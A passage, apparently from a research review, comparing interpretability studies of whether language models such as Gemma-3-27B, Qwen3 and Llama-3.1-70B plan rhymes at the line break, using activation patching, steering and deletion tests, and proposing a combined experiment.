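| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

These figures are for patching all layers at once. In the 11 smaller models, patching the line break produced the other rhyme at most 7% of the time. At the best single layer in Gemma-3-27B, the rate was 63% (95% confidence interval 48–78%). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, but the difference from the smaller models is far larger than that uncertainty. Replacing the last word's state with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence, almost never produced the other rhyme, so disruption alone does not explain the patching effect.

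The canonical correlation between the state at the line break and later activations would probably be high in all three of these models, because the probes found linear information about the coming rhyme in each state. But the rhyme depended substantially on that state only in Gemma-3-27B. The other two models appear to use the last word of the first line when they produce the rhyme.

A removal test could also miss a real dependence if it edits only one component at a time. In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced the rhyme information to five attention heads that carry it from the last word to the line break. Patching any one of them had no measurable effect, and patching the top three had almost none, but patching all five produced the other rhyme 46% of the time.

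### Model, task or criterion

In both rhyme studies, intervening on the last word of the first line works in most models. The studies differ mainly in whether they interpret this as planning. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2, but for the models tested in both studies, their results match on which ones use the line break.

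The criterion also explains much of the disagreement about Qwen3. Maar and colleagues found that the words before a rhyme helped produce it, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found little sign of this. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* continued steering while the model chose the last word, so the model had direct access to the new rhyme and the preceding words could add little. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the opening line, which makes their test more sensitive to the effect of the preceding words, but also to the effect of a shared theme.

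Nainani and colleagues use a different test, which requires a feature to point to the exact future word. A model that stores only the sound of a rhyme and picks the word later might fail this test but pass the steering test. This could explain why they found improvisation in Gemma-2-2B while Maar and colleagues found planning in even smaller models. Nainani and colleagues also base their conclusion about verse on a single couplet.

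The task also matters, since Qwen3-14B plans for the noun when it chooses an article but shows little planning across a line of verse. Models still differ when the task and criterion are the same. Size alone does not explain these differences, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B and does not use the line break. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training explains them.

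None of these experiments fully separates a planned rhyme from a planned theme while also testing the words in between. Ma and Rui used near-synonyms to keep the theme almost constant, but they scored only the rhyme, and their listed prompts already contain the first words of the second line. Combining their pairs with the deletion test of Maar and colleagues would fill this gap. A researcher could swap the states at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, let the model write the whole second line, then remove the first line and the final word and see whether the model produces the swapped rhyme again. Swapping only the canonical variables, instead of the whole state, would show whether the directions CCA finds are the ones that carry the rhyme.
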